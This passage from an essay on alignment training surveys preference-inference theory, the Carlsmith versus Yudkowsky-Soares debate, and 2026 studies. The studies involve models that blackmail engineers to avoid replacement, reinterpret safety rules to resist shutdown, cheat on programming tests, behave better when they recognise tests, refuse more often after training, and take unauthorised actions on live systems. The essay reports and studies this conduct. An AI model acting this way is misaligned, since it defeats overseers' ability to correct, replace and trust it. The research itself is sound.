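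One reader objected that the model can write notes and could learn to phrase them so that its early layers can use the new idea. Byrnes answered that notes are more text, and that no text could explain eigenvectors to such a model within a single pass through its layers. Nobody has run the experiment. The mathematical successes of 2026 don't settle the question, because developers had also trained those systems by reinforcement learning, on text full of mathematics.

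Developers could let the imitator keep learning from results, but the safety case would then no longer hold. If a car cloned from a driver who brakes at amber 80 per cent of the time keeps adjusting its weights to shorten its journeys, it will soon brake less often than the driver did, and developers can no longer use the driver's record to predict what it will do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains the problem more generally. Later learning changes the same weights that store a model's safety training, so a model that can forget old skills can also forget its safety training.

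Retraining the imitator regularly on what people have recently learned would preserve the safety case, but the system would always lag behind the people it copies. It would also need to model human quirks and mistakes that a reward-driven system can ignore, which takes data and computing power. A developer who gives up the safety case may therefore build a powerful system sooner.

### Inferring what people want

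Another approach is to work out what people are trying to achieve and have the system pursue that. The system could then do better than its demonstrators and avoid copying their mistakes, but it would first have to identify which actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it cannot do this from behaviour alone, even if it favours simple explanations.

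They split a person into a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. All the person's rationality and all their biases belong to the planner. An explanation fits if

p(R) = π

where π is the person's policy, meaning what they would do in every situation. Take somebody who chooses cake over fruit every evening. At least three explanations fit:

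| Explanation | Value of cake | Value of fruit | How the person chooses | What a system serving those values would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest value | Provide cake |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest value | Keep cake away |
| No preferences | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever the values are | Nothing in particular |

The same construction works for any policy. If we assign a value of 1 to whatever the person would do in each situation and 0 to everything else, the person is perfectly rational. With the signs reversed, the same behaviour makes them fully anti-rational, meaning they always choose the worst option. Watching them in more situations doesn't help us tell which explanation is right, because both predict the same behaviour in all of them. Asking them doesn't help either, because answering is also behaviour, and a fully anti-rational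 person would choose the worst answer too.

Any reward function fits any policy if it is paired with a planner that produces that policy whatever the rewards are. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, without further assumptions, a system can't protect itself by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest loss that any course of action could cause.

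When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy takes a million bits. Applying p to R turns any explanation that fits into the policy. That step takes perhaps 100 bits, so no such explanation can be more than about 100 bits shorter than the policy. Each of the three explanations in the table can be built from the policy with a few more short instructions, so each takes only slightly more than a million bits and is among the simplest possible.

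Finding the explanation that people would consider reasonable would not be enough either. Another explanation, which reverses the sign of the rewards and has the planner pursue the opposite of them, fits the same behaviour and takes only a few more bits to describe. A system that chose between explanations by simplicity could end up working against everything the person wanted.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the reasonable explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to record exactly how irrational people are, including why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle what counts as irrational, even though cultures disagree about this and individuals change their minds. A contrived programming language could make the reasonable explanation the shortest, so their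 proved results depend on the language used, but the steps those results rely on are short in ordinary languages.

The choice between explanations matters a great deal here, because a system that acts on the inferred values will give the person cake under one explanation and take it away under another. Behaviour also couldn't separate Anderson's rival theories of mental imagery, but choosing between those made no practical difference.

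People often agree about which choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. The usual methods of inferring rewards make one such assumption, that people choose well apart from random noise, so they give wrong results for anyone whose mistakes are systematic. A language model may do better, since human writing is full of judgements about who is being foolish. But someone still has to decide to trust those judgements, and the theorem implies that no amount of observed behaviour can justify that decision. An imitator doesn't have to identify mistakes, because it copies the cake-eating either way.

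### Does a safe AI need human motives?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that training an AI to behave well will give it motives other than the intended ones. The online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might end up caring about smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and most likely about a mixture of such things. Any of these motives would get the barn painted, but they would lead to quite different behaviour if the AI became much cleverer or could change its surroundings.

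They expect the same of AIs trained to act kindly, and compare this with evolution, which "trained" people to reproduce but gave them other drives. Sperm banks offered men the chance of hundreds of children, and few queued up. In an informal online poll, Yudkowsky and Soares offered people a million children worldwide, each with one of their chromosomes, for one dollar. About 49 per cent declined. (They advise against taking the poll too seriously.)

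Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, accepts that AIs built with current methods may well have strange motives. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, argues that this prevents safety only for an AI that uses enormous power to pursue its own long-term aims, because those aims would have to be exactly right. He thinks developers should build AIs that follow instructions and reject options such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown. Such AIs can have strange motives, as long as they behave safely in the dangerous situations they actually meet.

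Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that gives the same verdicts in training. If honesty keeps the first AI safe, schmonesty may keep the second safe too, because the two concepts may also agree in the new cases that matter. Two honest people can disagree about far-fetched cases and still trust each other in ordinary life. An image classifier can have an inhuman concept of a cat and still recognise most cats in unfamiliar photographs, though making the most cat-like image possible would be a much harder test of its concept.

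The comparison with photographs assumes that nobody is searching for the classifier's mistakes. Suppose an AI with instructions to make money has 1,000 possible plans, and the 100 dishonest ones are the most profitable. If schmonesty wrongly allows just one dishonest plan, it classifies 99.9 per cent of the plans correctly, but the AI will choose that dishonest plan. Carlsmith grants that small errors are a real problem when a constraint has to hold back a strong drive for results. He suggests limiting which plans are open to the AI, and making the pursuit of results itself part of following instructions, so that an error makes the AI less useful rather than more dangerous.

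Carlsmith also doubts the comparison with evolution. Evolution couldn't have made our ancestors care about genetic fitness itself, because they had no concept of it, whereas language models learn what honesty means early in training, which makes honesty more likely to become one of their motives. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI can have a concept without acting on it. They cite cases in which ChatGPT encouraged users' delusions, even though, if asked, it would say that doing so was harmful.

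The two sides also disagree about what the behaviour of current models proves. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that only unusual, high-pressure cases can separate the theories, because an AI with strange drives would also behave well in typical ones. Their examples include an early version of Claude Opus 4 that tried to write self-propagating malware, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on programming tests. They also mention jailbreaks, unusual prompts that make a model ignore its rules.

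Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write flawed code also began to praise Nazism and misbehave in other ways. If bad behaviours go together, good ones may as well, so training one might produce others. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call this result a minor positive update. They doubt that whatever links the good behaviours is real goodness, or that it would govern a much more capable AI.

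Carlsmith replies that anyone who learns from the bad cases should also learn from the good ones, including the many unfamiliar situations in which models have behaved well. Suppose that an AI with sound motives behaves well in 95 per cent of unfamiliar situations and an AI with strange motives does so in 70 per cent. A good result then favours sound motives by 95 to 70, or about 1.36 to 1, while a bad result favours strange ones by 30 to 5, or 6 to 1, so it takes about six good results to cancel one bad one. Good behaviour is therefore evidence, but a list of bad cases can outweigh a good deal of it, and neither side has a proper count of how often models behave well in unfamiliar situations.

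The cases of bad behaviour may not support the theory of strange drives in particular. Carlsmith observes that models that deceived people or resisted shutdown mostly did so for recognisable reasons, such as being helpful or finishing a task. Yudkowsky and Soares would have stronger evidence if a model concluded in its private reasoning that it wanted a world humans would find worthless, and schemed to get it. Carlsmith had seen no such case by November 2025. Carlsmith's side would gain support if models trained on one range of situations still followed instructions in very different ones, provided they weren't behaving well just to mislead the testers.

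No safe test can include a real opportunity to take over. One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that an AI that cares only about reward would behave well for as long as it couldn't escape control, so developers could learn little from its record about what it would do afterwards. Carlsmith accepts that such scheming is a serious danger, but thinks developers may be able to keep the step from testing to real opportunities small. They could increase an AI's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, then test it thoroughly at that level before giving it more freedom. Even so, Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strangely motivated AIs that are smarter than people, and wants researchers to use the help of earlier, weaker AIs to find an alternative.

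## Teaching good conduct by example and by reasons

Carlsmith's case depends on AIs behaving well in situations their training did not cover. Developers usually try to achieve this with demonstrations of good conduct, but a model can match those for many different reasons. In 2026, two studies from Anthropic tested the effect of teaching models the reasons for good conduct as well. Some of these reasons came from model specifications, which are documents like Claude's constitution.

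### Two explanations for liking cream cheese

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning on demonstrations. In this stage the model trains on varied synthetic documents that discuss its specification, predicting the next token as in pre-training. Several principles can fit the same demonstrations, and the documents are meant to teach the model which of them the developer had in mind.

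They give the example of a developer who wants a model to prefer affordable, widely available things to expensive, scarce ones, but only has conversations in which an assistant states preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. These conversations are consistent with a general preference for affordable things, but also with a preference for American things or a taste in cheese that extends to nothing else.

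Li and colleagues wrote two specifications, one explaining the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, each on documents about one specification, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations. The first copy came to prefer more affordable items in art, transport and fashion. The second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed these values more weakly, so both stages contributed.

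Every cheese conversation fits all of these explanations, so by the earlier formula training should favour whichever takes the least information to specify. Without the documents, that might be the cheese preferences alone. If documents have already linked the assistant with affordability, the general taste may then take less information to specify.

This clearly shows that identical fine-tuning can produce different values. It is less clear that the model treats affordability as its reason for preferring cream cheese. The documents describe an assistant with certain tastes, and the cheese conversations may simply make the model identify more with that assistant and so adopt its other traits. Researchers could test this by writing documents that mention both the cheese preferences and the liking for affordable things but never connect them. If the model generalised just as well, that would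 suggest the explanation wasn't contributing to the generalisation.

### An email agent that is about to be replaced

Li and colleagues then tested the method on misconduct. The model works as a company's email agent and learns from the messages that the company may replace it. It could prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning data contained only conversations with a single question and reply, whereas the test involves long records and tool use. The model also has to notice the opportunity for itself, and behaving well means accepting its own replacement.

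The specification for this experiment explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge of its situation should distrust the argument that the end justifies the means. It also uses Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced.

The comparison method adapts deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about a written specification before it answers. It uses conversations that include such reasoning, but no documents.

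| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents alone nor the conversations alone came close to the combined result. The combination also beat the comparison method when the conversations contained no written reasoning.

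The advantage depends on how much fine-tuning the model gets. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer conversations to reach the same level of misconduct. Qwen3-32B needed about 10 times fewer when the conversations included reasoning, and 60 times fewer when they didn't. These savings don't count the documents. But with 80,000 conversations, provided they included reasoning, Qwen3-32B's misconduct was close to zero with or without the documents.

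That convergence could mean the test had become too easy to reveal a remaining difference, which is why Li and colleagues want harder tests. It could also mean that enough good examples teach the same thing as the documents, only more slowly. If so, explaining the specification would save data but wouldn't teach values that examples can't. The comparison across data sizes used only one training run per size, so it can't show which explanation is right.

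### Refusals with and without good reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked on the same kind of misconduct in Claude. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, rather than accidental rewards for this behaviour or a side effect of training for other abilities. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools, so in an unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training, including how AIs tend to behave in dramatic stories. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

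The obvious remedy was to train on scenarios like the test. Kutasov and colleagues generated about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant has a strong goal but passes up an unethical chance to advance it. Training Sonnet 4 on these reduced its average misconduct rate only from 22 to 15 per cent across three tests that offered chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

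The researchers then gave the model extra instructions while it generated the replies, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. They deleted these instructions before training. The assistant still turned down the unethical option in every transcript, but it was more likely to discuss its ethical obligations first. In one transcript, it considers altering performance data, observes that this would falsify records, and decides to document the unfair situation and use proper channels. Training on the best set of these replies reduced misconduct to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1 per cent.

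Both sets of transcripts show the same decision, so the result is fairly good evidence that the discussion around the decision matters. Repeating some of the measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set gave similar results. But the extra instructions may have changed other things, such as what the assistant does instead of misbehaving.

Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement by training on conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network its automated defences should be able to disrupt without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a number, explains why the decision belongs to the people responsible for the grid, and suggests ways to speed up their approval. Training on 3 million tokens of such advice matched the result of the 85-million-token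 set.

The advice format had little effect by itself, however. Claude wrote the conversations in several steps, and in the last one it rewrote each reply with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without that step, training reduced misconduct only from 22 to 19 per cent; with it, misconduct fell to about 1 per cent. Rewriting could have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two caused the larger drop.

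Training on scenarios close to the test also failed to reduce misconduct in a separate automated audit, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice had the best overall score in that audit. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, and it then almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the scenarios. Goodhart's law does apply here, because the blackmail rate had been a sign of a broader fault, and training on similar scenarios reduced the rate without reducing the fault much.

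*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Sonnet 4.5's rate of misconduct on Anthropic's existing alignment tests fell to zero partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers weakened the internal signal associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. A low misconduct rate in any capable model needs a similar check before it counts as evidence of good values.

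### Knowing the constitution and acting on it

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, such as invented blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. They found that these documents taught the constitution's contents better than chats containing the same information. They suspect this is because models usually learn facts from documents, whereas a chat full of unfamiliar claims may train a model to make things up when it acts as the assistant. If so, the risk is the same as in training a student model on answers it hasn't learned.

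Kutasov and colleagues added fictional stories, which can describe a character's reasons and state of mind as well as its actions. About 12,000 of these showed AIs setting boundaries, handling criticism of themselves and staying calm in difficult conversations. None was aimed at the misconduct in the tests. Adding the stories reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. A large set of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The researchers don't know whether the psychological content matters, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would work as well.

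A model could memorise the constitution without acting on it. To check for this, the researchers compared many experimental models. Those that recalled more facts about the constitution also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and did better on the blackmail test. The researchers conclude that the models were "somewhat internalizing the content".

The correlation is weaker support for this than it looks, because the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more documents could improve recall and conduct separately. Kutasov and colleagues also found that later reinforcement learning improved factual recall without improving answers to open-ended questions, so better recall of the document doesn't always bring more apparent agreement with it. The reduction in blackmail is better evidence, because the constitution doesn't mention the test scenarios and reciting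 it would not have been enough to pass.

A more direct sign that the models had not fully internalised the values is that they answered differently when the researchers asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The gap remained when fine-tuning included high-quality replies that agreed with the constitution, and it was still there in Opus 4.5. The two answers would make sense if the models had learned the values partly as facts about a character called Claude instead of fully adopting them.

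These gains survived further training. When Kutasov and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a smaller Claude model, those first trained on constitutional documents and good chat data kept their advantage. Varied training also helped. Misconduct fell faster when the researchers added tool descriptions and more complicated instructions to ordinary safety chats, even though the tools weren't useful for the tasks.

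### More rules or explained rules

A developer who doesn't trust examples alone can explain the values behind them or write more detailed rules. Askell and Carlsmith expect values that a model understands to hold up better than constraints imposed without explanation. The opposing view is that values are too vague to control behaviour in new situations, and that a longer list of rules would cover more of those situations.

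Li and colleagues tested both views with three specifications that shared five core rules. The first gave only the rules. The second explained the values and motives behind each rule. The third was as long as the second but divided each rule into many narrower ones. They then trained the Qwen models on equal amounts of material for each specification.

Both longer specifications reduced misconduct compared with the five bare rules. They differed most clearly in what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. For example, an agent with a rule about protecting company data might argue that it has to stop its replacement in case the new system leaks that data.

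| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with many subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with explained values | 2% | 0% |

Explanations therefore worked better than subrules against this fault, especially in Qwen2.5-32B. However, the fine-tuning included written reasoning, and the researchers looked for misuse in that same kind of text. A model may learn not to write a bad argument but keep the tendency behind it, although the fall in misconduct suggests that more than the wording changed.

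Explaining a rule also helps clarify what it covers. If a company tells a new employee not to forward customer files "because they contain home addresses", the employee can work out that the rule also covers a photograph of an address label but not a blank form. The employee needn't care about anybody's privacy to work this out. Explanations could likewise help a model understand what the developer wants without necessarily improving its motives.

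### A principle or a broader pattern

These methods still train behaviour rather than the process that produces it, although the behaviour the model learns to match is richer. Kutasov and colleagues state that "reasoning" in their fine-tuning transcripts means the explanation the assistant gives to the user, and that they had switched off the model's private reasoning. The documents and stories are also text for the model to predict.

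When the desired behaviour includes giving reasons as well as acting well, fewer unintended processes can produce it. A model that turns down blackmail because it has learned to ignore certain emails can match examples that show only a refusal, but it would have trouble writing a relevant argument against blackmail in each new case. However, it could learn to write the arguments separately from whatever controls its actions, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to explain addition as carrying digits while using a different method to add.

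The results give some evidence against a complete separation of this kind. The advice data contained explanations but no actions by the assistant, yet it changed how the model acted when it had tools and a reason to misuse them. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) offers related evidence from a simpler task. Researchers trained a model on explanations of its answers to multiple-choice questions that came with hints, and also trained it to answer nonsense questions it could not have seen before. Its explanations matched its newly learned behaviour better than the original model's behaviour, even though the training explanations had stayed the same. The experiment shows that training can connect explanations with behaviour, though how a hint affects an answer is much simpler than why a model refuses to blackmail someone.

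Even so, the model may have learned a broad pattern, such as sounding and acting like a thoughtful AI in a story about ethics, rather than the principle its explanations express. To tell these apart, a tester needs cases where the two lead to different actions. For example, the principle might be that an agent should accept legitimate decisions about its replacement and raise any objections openly. In one version of a test, the company's director orders the agent's replacement. In the other, the order comes from a thief who has stolen the director's password, and the agent can see this from the emails. A model that has learned "accept being replaced" will comply in both versions, while a model that follows the principle will comply in the first and alert the company in the second. If the tester writes 100 such pairs and counts only the pairs with two correct responses, the first model scores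 zero, though it would get half of the individual cases right.

The tester can also vary details that are irrelevant to the principle. Whether blackmail is wrong doesn't depend on the AI's name, so Sonnet 4's worse behaviour under other names suggests that its good conduct was partly tied to a character. That result predates the new training, but the remaining difference between the model's answers about what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think suggests that the newer methods have not fully removed the problem.

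A further test would be to change the facts behind a reason. Suppose a specification tells an agent to leave a decision to its managers because they have information that the agent lacks. Developers could train a copy of the model on documents saying that the managers have no such information, as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs about the grader. If the agent's deference depends on the reason, it should weaken. Developers may not want this, however, because anyone who can persuade the model that a reason doesn't apply could then change its conduct. This is one argument for keeping a few firm rules as well.

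Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied how training on one value affects others. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained separate copies of four open models on single values, using 49 of them in the main comparison. They then put each copy in situations where two values recommended different actions. If a is how strongly the original model's actions favoured some other value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a′ is the figure after training, the effect is

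(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ is at least a, and (a′ − a) / a otherwise

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 scores 0.5, because it closes half of the remaining gap. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 scores −0.5.

Liu and colleagues found that the similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted how training a model on one would affect the other, with a correlation of 0.05. If models learned values as people state them, training on one value should mostly strengthen others with similar descriptions. The correlation was 0.45 when the researchers instead compared the model's internal activity as it processed replies that supported or opposed each value. Comparing the text of example replies also worked much better than comparing descriptions.

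This suggests that the effects of training spread more between similar behaviours than between similarly worded principles. It doesn't show that models lack principles, since two principles can sound alike and recommend different actions. The researchers had also removed near-duplicates from their list, which excluded the pairs for which similar wording would have been most informative. But a developer can't assume that training on one sentence of a constitution will strengthen the sentences that resemble it. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

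### Rewarding good conduct in medical conversations

A model may not need to learn explicit reasons before its good conduct will generalise, although the Anthropic studies might suggest that it does. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI rewarded a model for showing good traits in realistic conversations, without first preparing it with synthetic documents.

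They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and generated conversations that test them in 12 areas such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation has its own criteria for a good reply. In one, a user writing about turmeric as a treatment for Crohn's disease can't find a study the assistant cited earlier. A good reply retracts the claim, doesn't invent a new citation, and distinguishes evidence on Crohn's disease from evidence on a related illness. These conversations replaced 5 per cent of the model's usual reinforcement learning data.

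The new model did better than one with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which covered areas including deception, cheating on tasks and harmful advice. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then restricted the new conversations to health. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. This transfer is hard to explain as habits about medicine, and a sceptic who accepts the Goodhart objection would not expect it.

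Practice in discussing dilemmas was evidently not enough without the original reward. With that reward, the model improved significantly on seven of ten representative evaluations. It improved significantly on none when the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions.

Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. The new model refused 23.9 per cent of requests in the alignment evaluations and 2.7 per cent in everyday chats, compared with 13.2 per cent and 1.5 per cent for the ordinary model. But on questions that neither model refused, the new model still did better in 19 of 20 evaluations. It may also have learned to recognise tests. It improved on 14 of 16 evaluations that used material from real users, which should look less like tests, though the average gain was only 3.6 points.

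OpenAI's result weakens the claim that explanations have to come first, but it doesn't show that conduct without reasons is enough, because the model was also rewarded for giving reasons. One of the rewarded traits is the ability to explain one's own thinking, and many of the criteria reward a reply for stating what is uncertain or risky. The two companies also used different methods. Kutasov and colleagues' least effective data consisted of finished refusals for the model to copy, whereas OpenAI's model wrote its own replies and learned from their scores.

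Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that good behaviour in different areas may depend on a few shared traits. They found partial support in the scores of many OpenAI models, where models that did well on one alignment evaluation tended to do slightly better on others. The average correlation was only about 0.11, so general good character, if these models have it, accounts for a small part of their scores.

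Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the training. A prompt telling the model to give poor medical guidance lowered the ordinary model's average score on five health evaluations by 0.25, and the new model's by 0.12. The two models responded about equally to a prompt encouraging careful guidance. The researchers then fine-tuned the new model on bad medical advice. Its score on a set of alignment questions fell by 0.07, compared with 0.46 for a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that this second comparison can't separate the effect of rewarding good traits from the effect of reinforcement learning in general.

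Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to replicate the work in *Beneficial Trait RL*, writing their own training data because OpenAI's isn't public. They reproduced the main findings on GPT-OSS-20B, one of OpenAI's open models, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their data wasn't good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models had less room to improve. Either explanation would be consistent with OpenAI's result, but neither has been tested, so the effect may depend on the model.

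### Training that changes behaviour only in some contexts

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, another Anthropic researcher gave a less encouraging assessment. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey investigates the failures of these methods, but the assessment is a judgement rather than an experimental result, and Lindsey gives no rate to compare with the fall from 22 per cent to 3 per cent.

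Incidents from the summer of 2026 suggest the same thing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations, and a fourth in which Claude Mythos 5 took several unauthorised actions on the internet while the UK AI Security Institute was testing it. The testers had deliberately switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, and in the first three cases a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic blames its operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

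Those are close to the faults that explained values should correct. By then Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in its production models since Opus 4.5, so a model trained with them can do very well on tests of blackmail and still break into a computer to finish an assignment. This doesn't mean that the methods failed, because nobody knows how often the same models would have done such things without them, and the evaluations had asked the models to attack computer systems.

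The good and bad results are compatible if training on reasons improves conduct across many situations but can't outweigh strong pressure from other training. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their own methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning rewards cheating. A model may spend far more of its training finishing difficult tasks than discussing ethics, and if an automatic checker rewards it whenever the task is done, it gets steady practice at putting the task first. Adding more explanations to the constitution would not change what that checker rewards.

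## Rewarding the steps instead of the result

Outcome supervision gives a model feedback only on its final result, as when a checker tests whether a task is done. Developers can instead use process supervision, which gives feedback on each step of the model's visible work. Most of the research concerns written solutions to math problems, where the steps are lines of working.

### Two mistakes that cancel out

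Suppose a café sells 14 sandwiches at £6 each and 9 coffees at £3 each, and a model has to work out the takings. It writes:

1. 14 × 6 = 94
2. 9 × 3 = 27
3. 94 + 27 = 111

The café did take £111, so outcome supervision rewards the solution, even though it contains two mistakes. In the first line, the model carried a 3 instead of a 2 and got 14 × 6 = 94 instead of 84. In the third line, it forgot to carry, which made the sum 10 too low and cancelled the first mistake. Rewarding the solution makes both mistakes more likely. If the café had sold only 5 coffees, the third line would have had nothing to carry, and the model would have answered £109 instead of £99. Process supervision marks the first and third lines wrong, whatever the total.

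*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a model reaching the right answer through faulty working. The model had to say how many face masks a man uses in two days. It correctly found that he uses 6 a day, then doubled this because "there are 2 days in a day".

Models probably guess and check more often than they make errors that cancel out. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewarding final answers encourages guessing and checking, because guessing earns more reward than giving up, and a correct answer gets the same reward whether the model derived it or searched for it. Testing this conjecture would take a controlled training experiment.

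### How developers score a step

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists three common sources of step labels: human annotators, sampled continuations and automated judges. Uesato and colleagues had annotators mark the first step with a major mistake. Steps before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. In the café solution, this rule labels 9 × 3 = 27 as incorrect even though the arithmetic is right, because each label describes all the work so far.

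Human labels are slow and expensive to collect. To label a step automatically, developers can have a model continue the solution from that point N times and calculate

score = (continuations that reach the right answer) / N

Suppose the model continues eight times from the faulty line, 14 × 6 = 94, and forgets to carry in only one continuation. That one reaches the correct total of £111 and the other seven reach £121, so the faulty line scores 1/8. From the correct line, 14 × 6 = 84, seven of eight continuations would reach £111, and the line would score 7/8.

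But if the model forgets to carry six times out of eight, the faulty line scores 6/8 and the correct one only 2/8, because 84 + 27 without the carry comes to 101. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that these scores still depend on the final answer. However, they are cheap to produce. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes an automatic method that produced 1.5 million step labels from 12,000 training problems.

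Developers usually train a process reward model to predict the labels, so that it can score new solutions by giving each step a probability q of being correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the reward for a step as log q, so adding the rewards over a solution is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. This penalises long solutions. A solution with twenty steps at 0.95 each has a product of 0.36, not much better than the 0.29 for a five-step solution with four steps at 0.99 and one at 0.3. Scoring each solution by its lowest step probability separates the two clearly, at 0.95 and 0.3.

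A developer can use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, to choose among several finished solutions, or to show a model where to start again.

### Two early experiments

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, using a model with 70 billion weights. They trained one version with rewards for correct final answers and another to imitate full solutions written by people. They count this imitation as process supervision because it trains the model on every step. Each system wrote 96 solutions per problem, then chose one either by taking the most common answer or by using a reward model. Annotators then checked each system's solutions to 200 problems it had answered correctly, looking for faulty steps.

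| What the model learned from | How the system chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewards for final answers | Reward model trained on results | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on results | 14.8% | 4.4% |
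| Human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Learning from full solutions barely improved the final answers but considerably reduced faulty reasoning behind correct ones. The figures for faulty steps are rough, because the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8 per cent in the first row would be 7.9 per cent if a fault counted only when both annotators saw it, and 31.7 per cent if it counted when either did.

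Unexpectedly, the predictions of the reward model trained on results agreed with the annotators' step labels 85 per cent of the time, but with the result labels it had trained on only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer. If so, training on results produced a model that checks the steps, which is evidence against the objection to behavioural training. They warn that this may be true only of mathematics, where a faulty step seldom leads to the right answer. In other areas, bad conduct can improve the result, as when an assistant raises its satisfaction ratings by manipulating users.

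The objection also implies that models with sounder working should do better on unfamiliar problems. But on pre-algebra problems from another data set, every model got between 60 and 70 per cent wrong, with no clear difference between kinds of supervision. Sounder working did seem to help the system identify reliable answers. When it could skip the 30 per cent of problems on which its confidence was lowest, the error rate fell about fivefold for models trained on human solutions and threefold for the one trained on final answers.

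In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that process supervision also gave significantly better final answers. They collected 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, and trained a reward model on these judgements. Their system used this model to solve 78 per cent of a representative sample of the test problems.

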